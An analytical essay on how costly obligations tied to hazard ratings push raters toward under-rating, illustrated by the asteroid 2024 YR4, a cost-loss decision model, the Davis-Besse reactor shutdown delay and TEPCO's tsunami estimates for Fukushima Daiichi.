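# How costly obligations attached to hazard levels push ratings down

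## Why a costly obligation can lower a rating

A hazard level is a grade on a scale of danger, such as a colour on a weather map, a number given to an asteroid, a letter given to a bond or a named tier for an artificial intelligence model. The rater is the person or body that assigns the grade. Levels exist because the evidence is usually too long and technical for the people who have to act on it. For example, a mayor can act on a red warning more easily than on fifty simulations of tomorrow's rain.

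Many hazard levels carry an attached obligation, meaning an action that a rule or published policy requires once a rater assigns the level, such as evacuating, shutting down, holding more capital, filing a public notice or keeping a product off the market. Legislators and regulators write some obligations into statutes and licences. Companies sometimes bind themselves, as AI developers do when they publish capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Sometimes a scale is created only to inform, and somebody later attaches a duty to it because the grades already exist, which is roughly what financial regulators did with credit ratings.

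The cost-bearer is whoever pays for the required action, often the rater or someone who hires the rater. Such a cost-bearer has a reason to want under-rating, the assignment of a lower level than the evidence available at the time supports. They may not act on it, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in determining whether they did.

### A scale whose raters pay nothing

The Torino scale for asteroids is a good contrast because none of its levels obliges anyone to act. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999, and NASA describes it as a tool primarily for communicating with the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the likelihood of a collision with the damage it would do. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localised destruction, with a note that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away.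 Levels 5 and 6 cover serious but uncertain threats of regional devastation and global catastrophe respectively, yet even there the wording is only that governmental contingency planning "may be warranted". At Level 7 it "is warranted".

In early 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 reached Level 3. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers, reported in its *Final Notification* (2025) that the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 was 1.2% on 27 January, peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% by 23 February. According to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, new observations from the Very Large Telescope halved the agency's estimate the day after the peak, and the rating soon dropped to Level 0. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth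 object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026 rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

One duty did apply, but it belongs to IAWN rather than to the scale. The network issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It sent its first formal notice of this kind to the UN's space office two days after 2024 YR4 passed that threshold, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Compliance required only a document and some risk of embarrassment a month later. The raters raised the rating as the impact probability rose, published it at its highest and withdrew it when telescope observations justified doing so.

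The absence of a costly obligation may not be the only reason for this candour. Centres at NASA and ESA, and a third called NEODyS, each calculated the probability using data from a worldwide network of observatories. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1% and ESA's at 2.8%, a gap that KVIA, an American television station, attributed to their different tools for determining the orbit. An agency that deliberately lowered its estimate would have stood out against the other two within hours. The raters therefore had nothing to gain from a low number and little chance of getting away with one, and this episode doesn't show how much each factor contributed to their candour.

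Astronomers have revised the scale once, in 2005. They changed the description of objects in Levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers", but the calculations behind the levels stayed the same, as Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, told Rayl (2005). They softened the wording without redefining a threshold, which would have meant changing the criteria for a level so that the same facts yield a lower rating.

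Suppose Level 3 had required whichever agency assigned it to build a deflection spacecraft out of its own budget. The 27 January estimate was 0.2 percentage points above the 1% threshold, a smaller margin than the innocent 0.3-point difference between NASA's and ESA's peak figures. An agency might have stayed below the threshold for a while by choosing a different reputable orbit model or waiting for a few more nights of data, and no outsider could have called it a lie. The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor was in a similar position in 2001, when the open question was whether to shut down early for an inspection.

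### A decision model

A small model makes the incentive more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out a good deal.

Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, *C* the cost of the obligation and *H* the harm that the obligation would prevent. The high level costs *C* whatever happens. The low level costs nothing if the hazard is not real and *H* if it is, which comes to *pH* on average. Society as a whole therefore does better with the high level when *pH* is at least *C*, that is, when

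*p* ≥ *C*/*H*.

Meteorologists have used this rule, which they call the cost-loss model, for about a century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper and collects the few real-world values of the ratio. They are low, at about 0.03 for farmers drying raisins and 0.125 for authorities gritting winter roads. People with ratios this low should act even when the bad weather probably won't come. The same reasoning supports a precautionary rating, which treats something as having reached a level because nobody can rule out that it has.

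Next, hand the decision to a rater who pays all of *C* but suffers only a share *s* of *H*. If the hazard proves real, there is a chance *q* that someone catches the understatement, and the rater then pays a penalty *F*. The low level now costs the rater *p*(*sH* + *qF*) on average, so the rater wants the high level only when

*p* ≥ *C*/(*sH* + *qF*).

Suppose an obligation costs $10 million and would prevent a harm of $1 billion. Society's cut-off is then a 1% probability of harm. A rater who would bear 5% of the harm and fears no penalty weighs the $10 million cost against a $50 million loss, so its cut-off is 20%. Between 1% and 20%, the rater prefers the low level and everyone else prefers the high one. At a probability of 10%, the low level saves the rater $5 million on average and leaves other people with an expected loss of $95 million.

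Penalties narrow the gap between the rater's cut-off and society's, but closing it can take a very large fine. A 50% chance of a $100 million fine adds $50 million to the rater's expected loss and lowers the cut-off to 10%, which is still ten times society's. To close the gap, the expected fine, *qF*, has to equal the part of the harm that falls on others, here $950 million. With a 50% chance of detection, that requires a fine of $1.9 billion, nearly twice the total harm.

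| Who decides | What they bear | Lowest *p* at which they want the high level |
|---|---|---|
| Society | All of *C*, all of *H* | 1% |
| Rater | All of *C*, 5% of *H*, no penalty | 20% |
| Rater | The same, with a 50% chance of a $100 million fine | 10% |
| Rater | The same, with a 50% chance of a $1.9 billion fine | 1% |
| Rater | All of *C*, 0.5% of *H*, no penalty | None |
| Rater | None of *C*, some blame for misses | Anything above zero |

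In the fifth row, the worst case, the rater's own stake in the harm is smaller than the cost of the obligation, so the formula gives a cut-off above 100% and the rater prefers the low level even when certain that the hazard is real.

Reducing the obligation *C* to $1 million lowers society's cut-off to 0.1% and the first rater's to 2%. The rater still requires a probability twenty times higher than society does, but the range in which they disagree shrinks from 19 percentage points to less than two, so far fewer hazards will fall inside it. This is the argument for loosening the link, which means weakening or removing the obligation so that the rater can be more candid. The drawback is that a high level then triggers less action.

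In the last row, by contrast, a rater who loses nothing from a false alarm but is blamed for a miss has a cut-off of zero and will over-rate. Real raters usually lose at least some credibility from a false alarm. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) gives a formula for such cases, in which the best cut-off is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If townspeople think a missed flood is three times as bad as a false alarm, forecasters should warn them when the chance of a flood reaches 25%. For a rater who would lose the equivalent of $100,000 over a false alarm and $50 million over a miss, the cut-off is about 0.2%, a fifth of what society would choose in the example above. The model doesn't assume that raters are timid or reckless by nature, and a rater who bore the same share of both costs and faced no penalty would choose the cut-off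 that society wants.

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, ran a version of this comparison on real forecasts. They sorted rainfall predictions for the English county of Devon over two winters into eight categories. For each category, they worked out which of Britain's four warning colours would minimise average losses for two imaginary people, using the same forecasts and probabilities for both. The first was a member of the public, who loses 25 points from a needless red warning and 100 from heavy rain with no warning. The second was a forecaster, who loses 70 points of reputation from the same needless red warning. Red was the best choice for the member of the public in the three wettest categories, but it was never the best choice for the forecaster.

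An earlier draft, *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, used a somewhat different table of losses for the public. In that draft, 25% of heavy-rain periods had a green warning under the forecaster's rule, compared with 3% under the householder's. These percentages are rough because they are based on fewer than twenty such periods.

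In this hypothetical example, Economou and colleagues chose the loss tables themselves. They did not observe any forecaster favouring their own interests, though they warned that forecasters may hedge in that direction unless the users' losses are stated openly. The UK Met Office's automated tool produced warnings much like those of the imaginary forecaster, with only one red in the winter of 2013–14. But that tool assigns colours from a fixed chart of likelihood and impact, so the resemblance is not evidence of motive. The exercise does establish that a change in who bears the losses can be enough to eliminate warnings at the top level of a scale, even when the forecast contains no error.

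The model assumes that people can put every consequence into numbers and that they care only about the long-run average, limits that Richardson points out in the simpler model it came from. It also assumes that everyone agrees on *p*. In practice people dispute *p*, and the person who estimates it is often a rater with a stake in the answer.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Two well-known generalisations about measurement describe related problems. The first came from British monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending, but the relationship broke down within a couple of years. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the same thing had happened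 in most developed countries, and that the relationship almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He put the observation in what he calls a jocular footnote for a conference in 1975. Takeda and Ueda quote the original wording, which says that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ...".

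Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out at about the same time, is more about how people behave. He argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. In one of his examples, police brought crime figures down during a publicised campaign against crime, partly by recording offences in less serious categories, which is very similar to lowering a hazard rating.

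The regularity in Goodhart's law can fail without anyone deliberately distorting a figure, though the law is often conflated with Campbell's. By Goodhart's account, the British monetary relationship broke down largely because banks began to compete for deposits in a new way once the old controls were lifted. Under-rating a hazard is closer to Campbell's law, which concerns the distortion of measures used to make decisions. It is narrower than either law because a costly obligation gives whoever must pay for it a reason to push the level down, whereas neither law specifies a direction.

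### Seven places where pressure can enter

A rater who prefers the low level can hardly write that the evidence supports the high one and then assign the low one. The preference therefore has to affect how the rater assesses the evidence, and the rater may not be aware of it.

1. What the rater looks for. A survey that nobody commissions finds nothing. Earthquake and tsunami estimates for Japanese nuclear plants depended partly on which past events and which faults engineers agreed to consider.
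2. What data people report. Readings can go missing or drift on their way to the rater, as in Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution.
3. Which model turns the data into an estimate. Large banks that measure their own risk can often choose among several defensible methods, and the choice affects how much capital they must hold.
4. The judgement of the level. Evidence seldom points to exactly one grade, and both credit-rating agencies and bank supervisors have discretion over where to come down.
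5. Timing. A high level next year is cheaper than a high level today, and "we need more data" is frequently true. The World Health Organization's decisions on whether to declare Ebola outbreaks an international emergency were in large part arguments about when.
6. The definition of the threshold. The facts stay put and the line moves, or the wording turns out to admit a second reading, a question that arises with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.
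7. The reading of the obligation. The rater concedes the level and then takes a narrow view of what it requires. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings for cybersecurity, and the new laws that bind AI developers to thresholds, both raise the matter of what exactly a level sets in motion.

Some of these routes fit the definition of under-rating better than others. If nobody has looked for a hazard, a low level may accurately reflect the evidence available at the time, and the problem is that there was too little of it. Reading the obligation narrowly does not change the rating. Both are on the list because the cost of the obligation motivates them, and because closing off one route tends to make the others more attractive. For example, an agency that prescribes the model by regulation still leaves room to choose the data that go into it.

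### Telling under-rating from honest error

An outcome alone is weak evidence of whether a rating was right. Level 3 was the right rating for the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 18 February 2025, even though the asteroid is going to miss. Likewise, a disaster can follow a sound low rating, because an event with a 2% probability happens about one time in fifty. A rating that was too low may also have an innocent explanation. The rater may have made an honest mistake, or may have correctly applied a threshold that someone else had set too high. In the second case, a disinterested rater with the same facts and definition would have given the same rating, and the complaint should go to whoever wrote the definition.

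Four kinds of evidence can help, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The most direct check is a second estimate of the same hazard by someone who does not bear the cost. A single discrepancy means little, since NASA and ESA differed over 2024 YR4 with no money at stake. But honest errors ought to fall on both sides of the truth, so a run of discrepancies that all favour the cost-bearer is hard to explain as chance, particularly if the original ratings cluster just under the line at which the obligation starts. The second measurer should also be checked for bias, because someone who bears none of the cost of false alarms is not neutral either, as the last row of the table shows.

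A change of rater allows a similar comparison over time or across sites. If a new rater paid by someone else finds higher hazard levels in the same places, the old arrangement may have been pushing ratings down. The new rater could also be more skilled or have better instruments. Random assignment deals with much of this problem because it stops the riskiest sites from ending up with one kind of rater, but hardly anyone outside Gujarat has managed it.

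Sometimes the obligation changes while the rater stays the same, as when a regulator raises the capital charge on a grade or drops a duty to report. If ratings then shift but the hazard does not, the obligation was probably influencing them. This test is hard to apply because governments tend to rewrite obligations after accidents and crises, when the hazard, or people's understanding of it, is also changing.

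Minutes, emails and testimony can show that a rater had the cost in mind, which no statistical comparison can do, but they are also the easiest evidence to over-read. They usually surface only after something has gone wrong and an investigator has the power to demand them, so they come from an unrepresentative set of cases. Evidence of a motive also doesn't prove that the rating was wrong. A manager who complains in writing about the price of a shutdown may still be looking at evidence that does not justify one, in which case the low rating was correct.

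## The delayed shutdown of the Davis-Besse reactor, 2001–2002

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station on Lake Erie in Ohio. In the autumn of 2001 its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep it running until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted it to shut down for an inspection by 31 December. The two sides compromised on 16 February. Soon after the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, calls this the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

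The NRC was the rater, but its decision was whether it still had "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe, not which number or colour to assign. If it lacked that assurance, it could order a shutdown, and FirstEnergy would bear the cost.

### The physical hazard

The fuel in a reactor of this type sits in a thick steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The lid, called the vessel head, is carbon steel about six inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through the head and held the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside of the head.

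The alloy in the nozzles is prone to cracking. A crack along a nozzle lets water seep out, but a crack around it is more dangerous because it can sever the nozzle. The pressure would then throw the nozzle out of the head, and water would escape through the hole. Emergency systems are supposed to replace the lost water, but if they fail, the fuel overheats and can melt.

In early 2001 operators found cracks running around nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors of the same general type. Twelve of those reactors either had known cracks or closely resembled Oconee in age and operating temperature. The NRC asked their operators to inspect by 31 December, which required shutting the reactors down, or to explain why waiting would be safe.

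### From a draft order to a compromise

By the start of November, ten of the twelve reactors had been inspected or were due to be inspected on time. The NRC gave another, at the D.C. Cook plant, 19 extra days because it had already been shut for part of the year. Davis-Besse was the only one left. All six of the other operating reactors from its manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had cracks running around the nozzles. FirstEnergy estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking at Davis-Besse.

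The NRC Inspector General (2002), the agency's internal watchdog, reconstructed the next two weeks in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft shutdown order, with a memo calling it "unacceptable" for a plant to run past 31 December without the inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November. About six days later a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could offer instead. By that afternoon FirstEnergy had offered to shut down six weeks earlier than planned, run the reactor 7°F cooler to slow the cracking, keep backup safety systems available and dedicate an operator to emergency cooling.

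On 28 November, 12 to 16 members of the NRC's staff debated the offer for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose the order over the offer. The manager who had called the meeting then asked whether a nozzle ejection or another significant safety event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The next day the three dissenters told the director that they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he accepted FirstEnergy's offer.

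The two votes were on different questions. An engineer can believe both that an accident is unlikely and that nobody can give reasonable assurance of safety. In the cost-loss model, an unlikely accident still justifies a shutdown if the harm would be large enough. The unanimous second vote therefore supports the delay less strongly than the NRC later claimed.

The standard of proof caused a similar difficulty. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the nozzles and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours if anyone found some, but nobody could confirm a leak without shutting the reactor down to look. Many staff members told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to take enforcement action without absolute proof of a violation, although the regulations required only a lack of reasonable assurance. One senior official also mentioned the burden of litigation. That worry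 was misplaced, because FirstEnergy's president had told the director that the plant would shut down voluntarily by the end of the year if the staff remained unconvinced, so a telephone call would have been enough.

### What the inspection found

The February 2002 inspection found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. This was less cracking than the NRC's cautious estimates had allowed for.

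During the repairs, however, workers discovered the cavity beside one nozzle. It was about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. Leaking water had left boric acid on the head, and some of it had stayed moist enough to dissolve the carbon steel. Only the stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's coolant at that spot. The lining was less than half an inch thick, was not designed to hold pressure, and had begun to bulge and crack. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. FirstEnergy had originally planned to shut the reactor down six weeks later than it did. In May 2004 the NRC estimated, with a good deal of uncertainty, that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from the date of the shutdown.

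The staff had been arguing about cracks, and none of them knew about the cavity. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, said that judging their decision by the corrosion was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" (Meserve 2003). His objection is reasonable, since a shutdown on 31 December would have uncovered the same damage. The delay added about seven weeks of operation with a hazard that nobody had assessed.

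### How much the owner's finances mattered

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC made the decision "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Company managers had explained that cost to senior NRC officials, and the company's president had raised it directly with the director. NRC staff acknowledged that they had also considered operators' finances when they first chose the December deadline. Reducing unnecessary regulatory burden was one of the agency's official goals, and the director said he took the "business case" into account as long as safety was maintained.

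Meserve, writing for all the commissioners, rejected the conclusion. He argued that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, that the bulletin had always let operators justify a later date, and that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about cracking. But he conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was promising.

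The dispute is hard to settle because records are missing. The NRC had no minutes or attendance list for the 28 November meeting, and its staff wrote down the full safety rationale a year later. When they briefed the commissioners' assistants on 30 November 2001, they said that the delay did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles. One official later told GAO's reviewers that FirstEnergy's measures were "window dressing", and the dedicated operator turned out to have other duties. GAO found nothing in the files that supported or refuted the Inspector General's conclusion about money.

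The interviews show that officials had the cost in mind, and the dates show that the agency changed course within two weeks without anyone inspecting the nozzles. This evidence does not show that officials thought the plant was dangerous and let it run anyway. There were also practical reasons for delay. One engineer thought the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, and replacement fuel would not arrive until February. The deadline had no technical basis, so the staff struggled to explain to the commissioners' assistants why the plant would be less safe in early January than on 31 December. The staff may also have come to share the concerns of the companies they regulated, as bank supervisors sometimes do.

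The case that cost distorted the evidence is stronger for FirstEnergy. For more than a decade, the company had put off a modification that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect, mainly because of the expense, so its workers had to look through openings of five by seven inches. In a 2006 agreement with the Department of Justice, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for a later shutdown date, and it paid $28 million. The company did not save money in the end, since the shutdown lasted until March 2004 and cost about $640 million.

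### The disputed risk estimate

The NRC's risk estimate had two main parts. Its staff put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant at about 1 in 50 per year. They took from FirstEnergy the chance that such an accident would go on to damage the reactor core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying them gives

(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or about 1 in 18,500. The estimated risk of core damage from all other causes at Davis-Besse was between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so the nozzles roughly doubled the danger for as long as the plant ran. For the seven weeks of the delay, the NRC gave the added probability as about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. (The multiplication actually comes to about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is not different enough to affect the argument.)

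GAO objected that this exceeded the NRC's own limits. The staff had borrowed guidance written for changes to operating licences, under which the NRC would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The nozzles added more than five times that amount.

In its reply, NRC (2004) called this a misreading. The figure of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ was for a full year of operation, which nobody had proposed. Averaged over the year, seven weeks of extra risk came to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the guidance allowed increases of that size after further analysis. GAO had also compared the seven-week probability with guidance on relaxing a plant's technical requirements, which suggested a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC's figure was ten times that limit. Averaging reasonably accounts for the shorter period, but it does not answer this objection. Officials told GAO that they had accepted much higher temporary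 risks at other plants.

The estimate's inputs were a bigger problem than its arithmetic. Three engineering professors who advised GAO concluded that the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion and leaks from lengthwise cracks. They also thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value. The NRC replied that leaks at the six similar reactors had left only small amounts of dry, harmless crystals, and that its staff had understood from FirstEnergy that workers had tried to clean the vessel head. Yet NRC staff had recognised in an internal 1994 memo that leaking coolant could corrode a vessel head, though they judged that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

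The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage at 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. This figure is not comparable with the one from 2001, which was less than a thousandth as large, because the later analysis combined the damaged head with faults in emergency pumps and in a sump that recirculates cooling water. The preliminary version, released in September 2004, covered the whole year before the discovery.

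The original estimate could have made the delay look sensible even to someone with no stake in FirstEnergy's profits. Suppose, for illustration, that a damaged core would cost society $100 billion. A probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ then gives an expected loss of $500,000, which is probably less than the cost of an unscheduled shutdown, so the cost-loss model favours waiting. Whether the NRC under-rated the hazard therefore depends largely on whether its staff should have trusted the estimate. Some of them told GAO they had relied on it, while one said he had ignored it.

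### The NRC's colour scale

The NRC also graded Davis-Besse on a formal scale. Since April 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has given colours to the problems inspectors find and the performance figures operators report. Where the staff can calculate the effect on the risk of core damage, the boundaries between colours are a factor of ten apart. They use separate criteria for security, emergency planning and other matters that don't fit this calculation.

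| Colour | Added risk of core damage, per year | Usual response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Routine inspections only |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, including whether the problem extends to other equipment |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A large team inspection of the plant's safety management |

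Several lower findings together can also trigger the more demanding inspections, and the NRC can shut a plant whose performance it considers unacceptable. The owner pays for the additional inspection hours and the work that follows, so small differences in method can be expensive for the owner. If the nozzle problem had been rated as a finding on this scale, it would have been yellow under GAO's annual figure but white under the NRC's averaged figure.

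Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the cavity. Lochbaum (2016) recalls in *Rapid Regulator Response*, a post on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, that in April 2002 the NRC named the plant among the country's best performers on the same day that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety. The NRC gave the damage a red finding in 2003.

Pressure to keep the colour low doesn't seem to be the main reason for the green record. NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the head and clogged air monitors but did not understand what they meant. The regional office was short of staff and concentrating on plants with known problems. In 2000 the NRC had dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes because inspectors rarely had time to use it. A good record also brought fewer inspections, which made it less likely that anyone would find a reason to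 change it.

A 2006 GAO review of the oversight process counted more than 4,000 findings over about five years, of which some 97% were green and only 12 were yellow or red. Most problems at a well-run plant are probably minor, so this is weak evidence of pressure to lower ratings. A cluster of risk estimates just below the boundary between green and white would be stronger evidence, but inspectors classify many green findings with a checklist, without calculating a risk.

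Owners can contest any finding above green. The NRC first sends them a preliminary colour, and they can reply in writing or present their case at a meeting. Once the colour is final, they have 30 days to appeal on limited grounds, such as the staff departing from their own guidance. After a heavy generator component fell at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2013, the NRC proposed a red finding for one of the reactors and settled on yellow after hearing from the owner. But it kept a 2011 red finding at Browns Ferry in Alabama despite an appeal. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and even a long run of reductions would be hard to interpret, because owners often bring real information about their equipment. They also have no reason to argue for a higher colour, so contests correct only the errors that hurt them.

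### Changes to the oversight in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise this system to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The agency made some changes that year, and the commissioners voted for a much larger revision on 25 March 2026. Together, the changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls them the most substantial since 2000 and reports a separate 50% cut in security inspection resources. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also stop leading mock attacks on power plants and will instead observe while owners run the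 drills.

The revision also affects which problems are given a colour. Inspectors document a finding only if it is "more than minor", and NRC staff recommended new criteria for that test. A fall in the number of green findings after 2026 could therefore mean that plants have improved, that inspectors are spending less time at them, or that inspectors are no longer recording some problems they would have recorded before.

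The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to better performance since 2000 and to inspections that took many hours but found very little. Cutting those inspections is sensible if they were capable of finding the problems that mattered. Davis-Besse is a reason to check whether they were, because its clean record came partly from what inspectors had failed to recognise or stopped looking for. The NRC commissioners have told staff to assess the combined effects of the changes, with a target date of December 2028. In a letter of 18 September 2026 published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated those effects before going ahead. So far there is evidence of less inspection, but it does not show that the NRC has given any plant too low a colour rating.

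### Fukushima and the International Nuclear Event Scale

The International Nuclear Event Scale carries hardly any costly obligations, so it offers a way to test how much of a low rating is due to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced it in 1990 to help explain events to the public. Its levels run from 1 to 7. Governments are supposed to report events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours, but no level requires anyone to evacuate a town or shut a reactor.

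Japan's first ratings of the Fukushima Daiichi accident were too low. An earthquake and tsunami disabled the plant's cooling systems on 11 March 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the accident Level 4 the next day, raised it to Level 5 on 18 March and to Level 7 on 12 April. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave on the evening of 12 March, even though the accident was then rated only Level 4.

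Uncertainty can explain much of this. The highest levels depend on how much radioactive material has escaped, and regulators needed weeks to estimate the amount because many of the plant's instruments had lost power. A rater who counts only what is confirmed will tend to start low and move up, even if they have nothing to gain from a low rating.

But uncertainty may not have been the whole explanation. On 15 March the head of France's nuclear safety authority put the accident at Level 6, although he had less access to information from the plant than his Japanese counterparts. Japan's regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it had a reputation to protect even if a higher rating imposed no formal duty. (Before the accident, by contrast, a higher tsunami estimate could mean expensive new defences.) Still, the Fukushima ratings make it harder to infer a financial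 motive from a low early rating. NRC staff at Davis-Besse were also reluctant to act on leaks that they expected but had not confirmed, and some of them might have hesitated even if a shutdown had cost FirstEnergy nothing.

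## Earthquake and tsunami estimates for Japanese nuclear plants

In Japan, the company that owns a nuclear plant estimates the largest tsunami and the strongest earthquake that the plant should withstand, and the national regulator reviews the estimates. Unlike at Davis-Besse, the owner therefore both rates the hazard and pays for what the rating requires. The hazard level is a number, in metres of water or units of acceleration, and the owner must make the plant strong enough to withstand it. A higher number can mean a new sea wall, stronger supports for pipes and equipment, or more years without selling electricity.

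### Fukushima Daiichi and the 15.7-metre estimate

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) put four of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above the sea. The original 1960s design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In early 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that relied mainly on tsunamis in the historical record.

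In July of that year, government earthquake researchers warned that an earthquake like the one that caused a deadly tsunami in 1896 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep-sea boundary that runs past Fukushima. They estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any one stretch of it. Historians know of no such earthquake off Fukushima.

The regulator told operators in 2006 to recheck their plants against new guidelines, so TEPCO had to decide whether to use this forecast. In March 2008 its subsidiary took a model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and simulated the waves. The highest simulated wave reached about 15.7 metres above sea level at the southern end of the site, nearly six metres above the ground around the reactors.

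Engineers presented the result in June to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. At a second meeting, on 31 July, they told him that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the earthquake source. Meanwhile, TEPCO would finish its recheck with the older method and build defences later if the study showed they were needed. The company did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the area around the reactors to as much as 15.5 metres above sea level. The plant lost nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down.

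If the cost of defences influenced this decision, it affected the timing and the choice of model. TEPCO had investigated and calculated the hazard but kept the old figure in force while it waited for more study.

Muto's defence is that the estimate was too uncertain to act on, and several facts support it. The government's researchers rated their own forecast C on a scale from A to D for both the location and the probability of these earthquakes. The government's disaster-planning council left the Fukushima scenario out of its plans, and the civil engineers' standard method did not include it either. It is also normal for an engineer to ask a professional society to settle a disagreement among specialists.

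Other people read the same evidence differently. Fumihiko Imamura, a tsunami specialist whom TEPCO consulted in February 2008, advised its staff to consider the scenario because nobody could rule it out. Another operator, Japan Atomic Power, used the forecast when it planned embankments and waterproofing at its Tokai 2 plant farther south, although it had a similar financial reason to wait.

Under the cost-loss model, even a doubtful forecast could have justified building something. A sea wall that cost 50 billion yen and prevented an accident costing 21.5 trillion yen (the government's 2016 estimate for the real one) would be worth building if the chance of such an accident over the wall's lifetime were above about 0.2%. A twentieth of the 6% forecast would still be above that threshold. But this calculation uses hindsight about the harm and assumes that the wall would have worked. Japan's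 Supreme Court found in 2022 that it probably would not have, and rejected claims that the state was liable for failing to order defences. The real earthquake was far larger than the simulated one, and water came over the eastern side of the site as well as the south-east, where the wall would mainly have stood. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the state should also have required waterproofing.

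### The evidence about TEPCO's motives, and the court rulings

The National Diet's investigation commission called the accident man-made in its *Official Report* (2012). It concluded that TEPCO resisted new safety rules because they would have interfered with running its plants and weakened its position in possible lawsuits. An operator that strengthens a plant gives opponents an argument that the plant was unsafe before, and they may ask a court to close it until the work is complete. The commission also found that the regulators had largely gone along with the industry. In a reform document later in 2012, TEPCO acknowledged a fear that admitting the need for better protection against severe accidents would lead to shutdowns and litigation.

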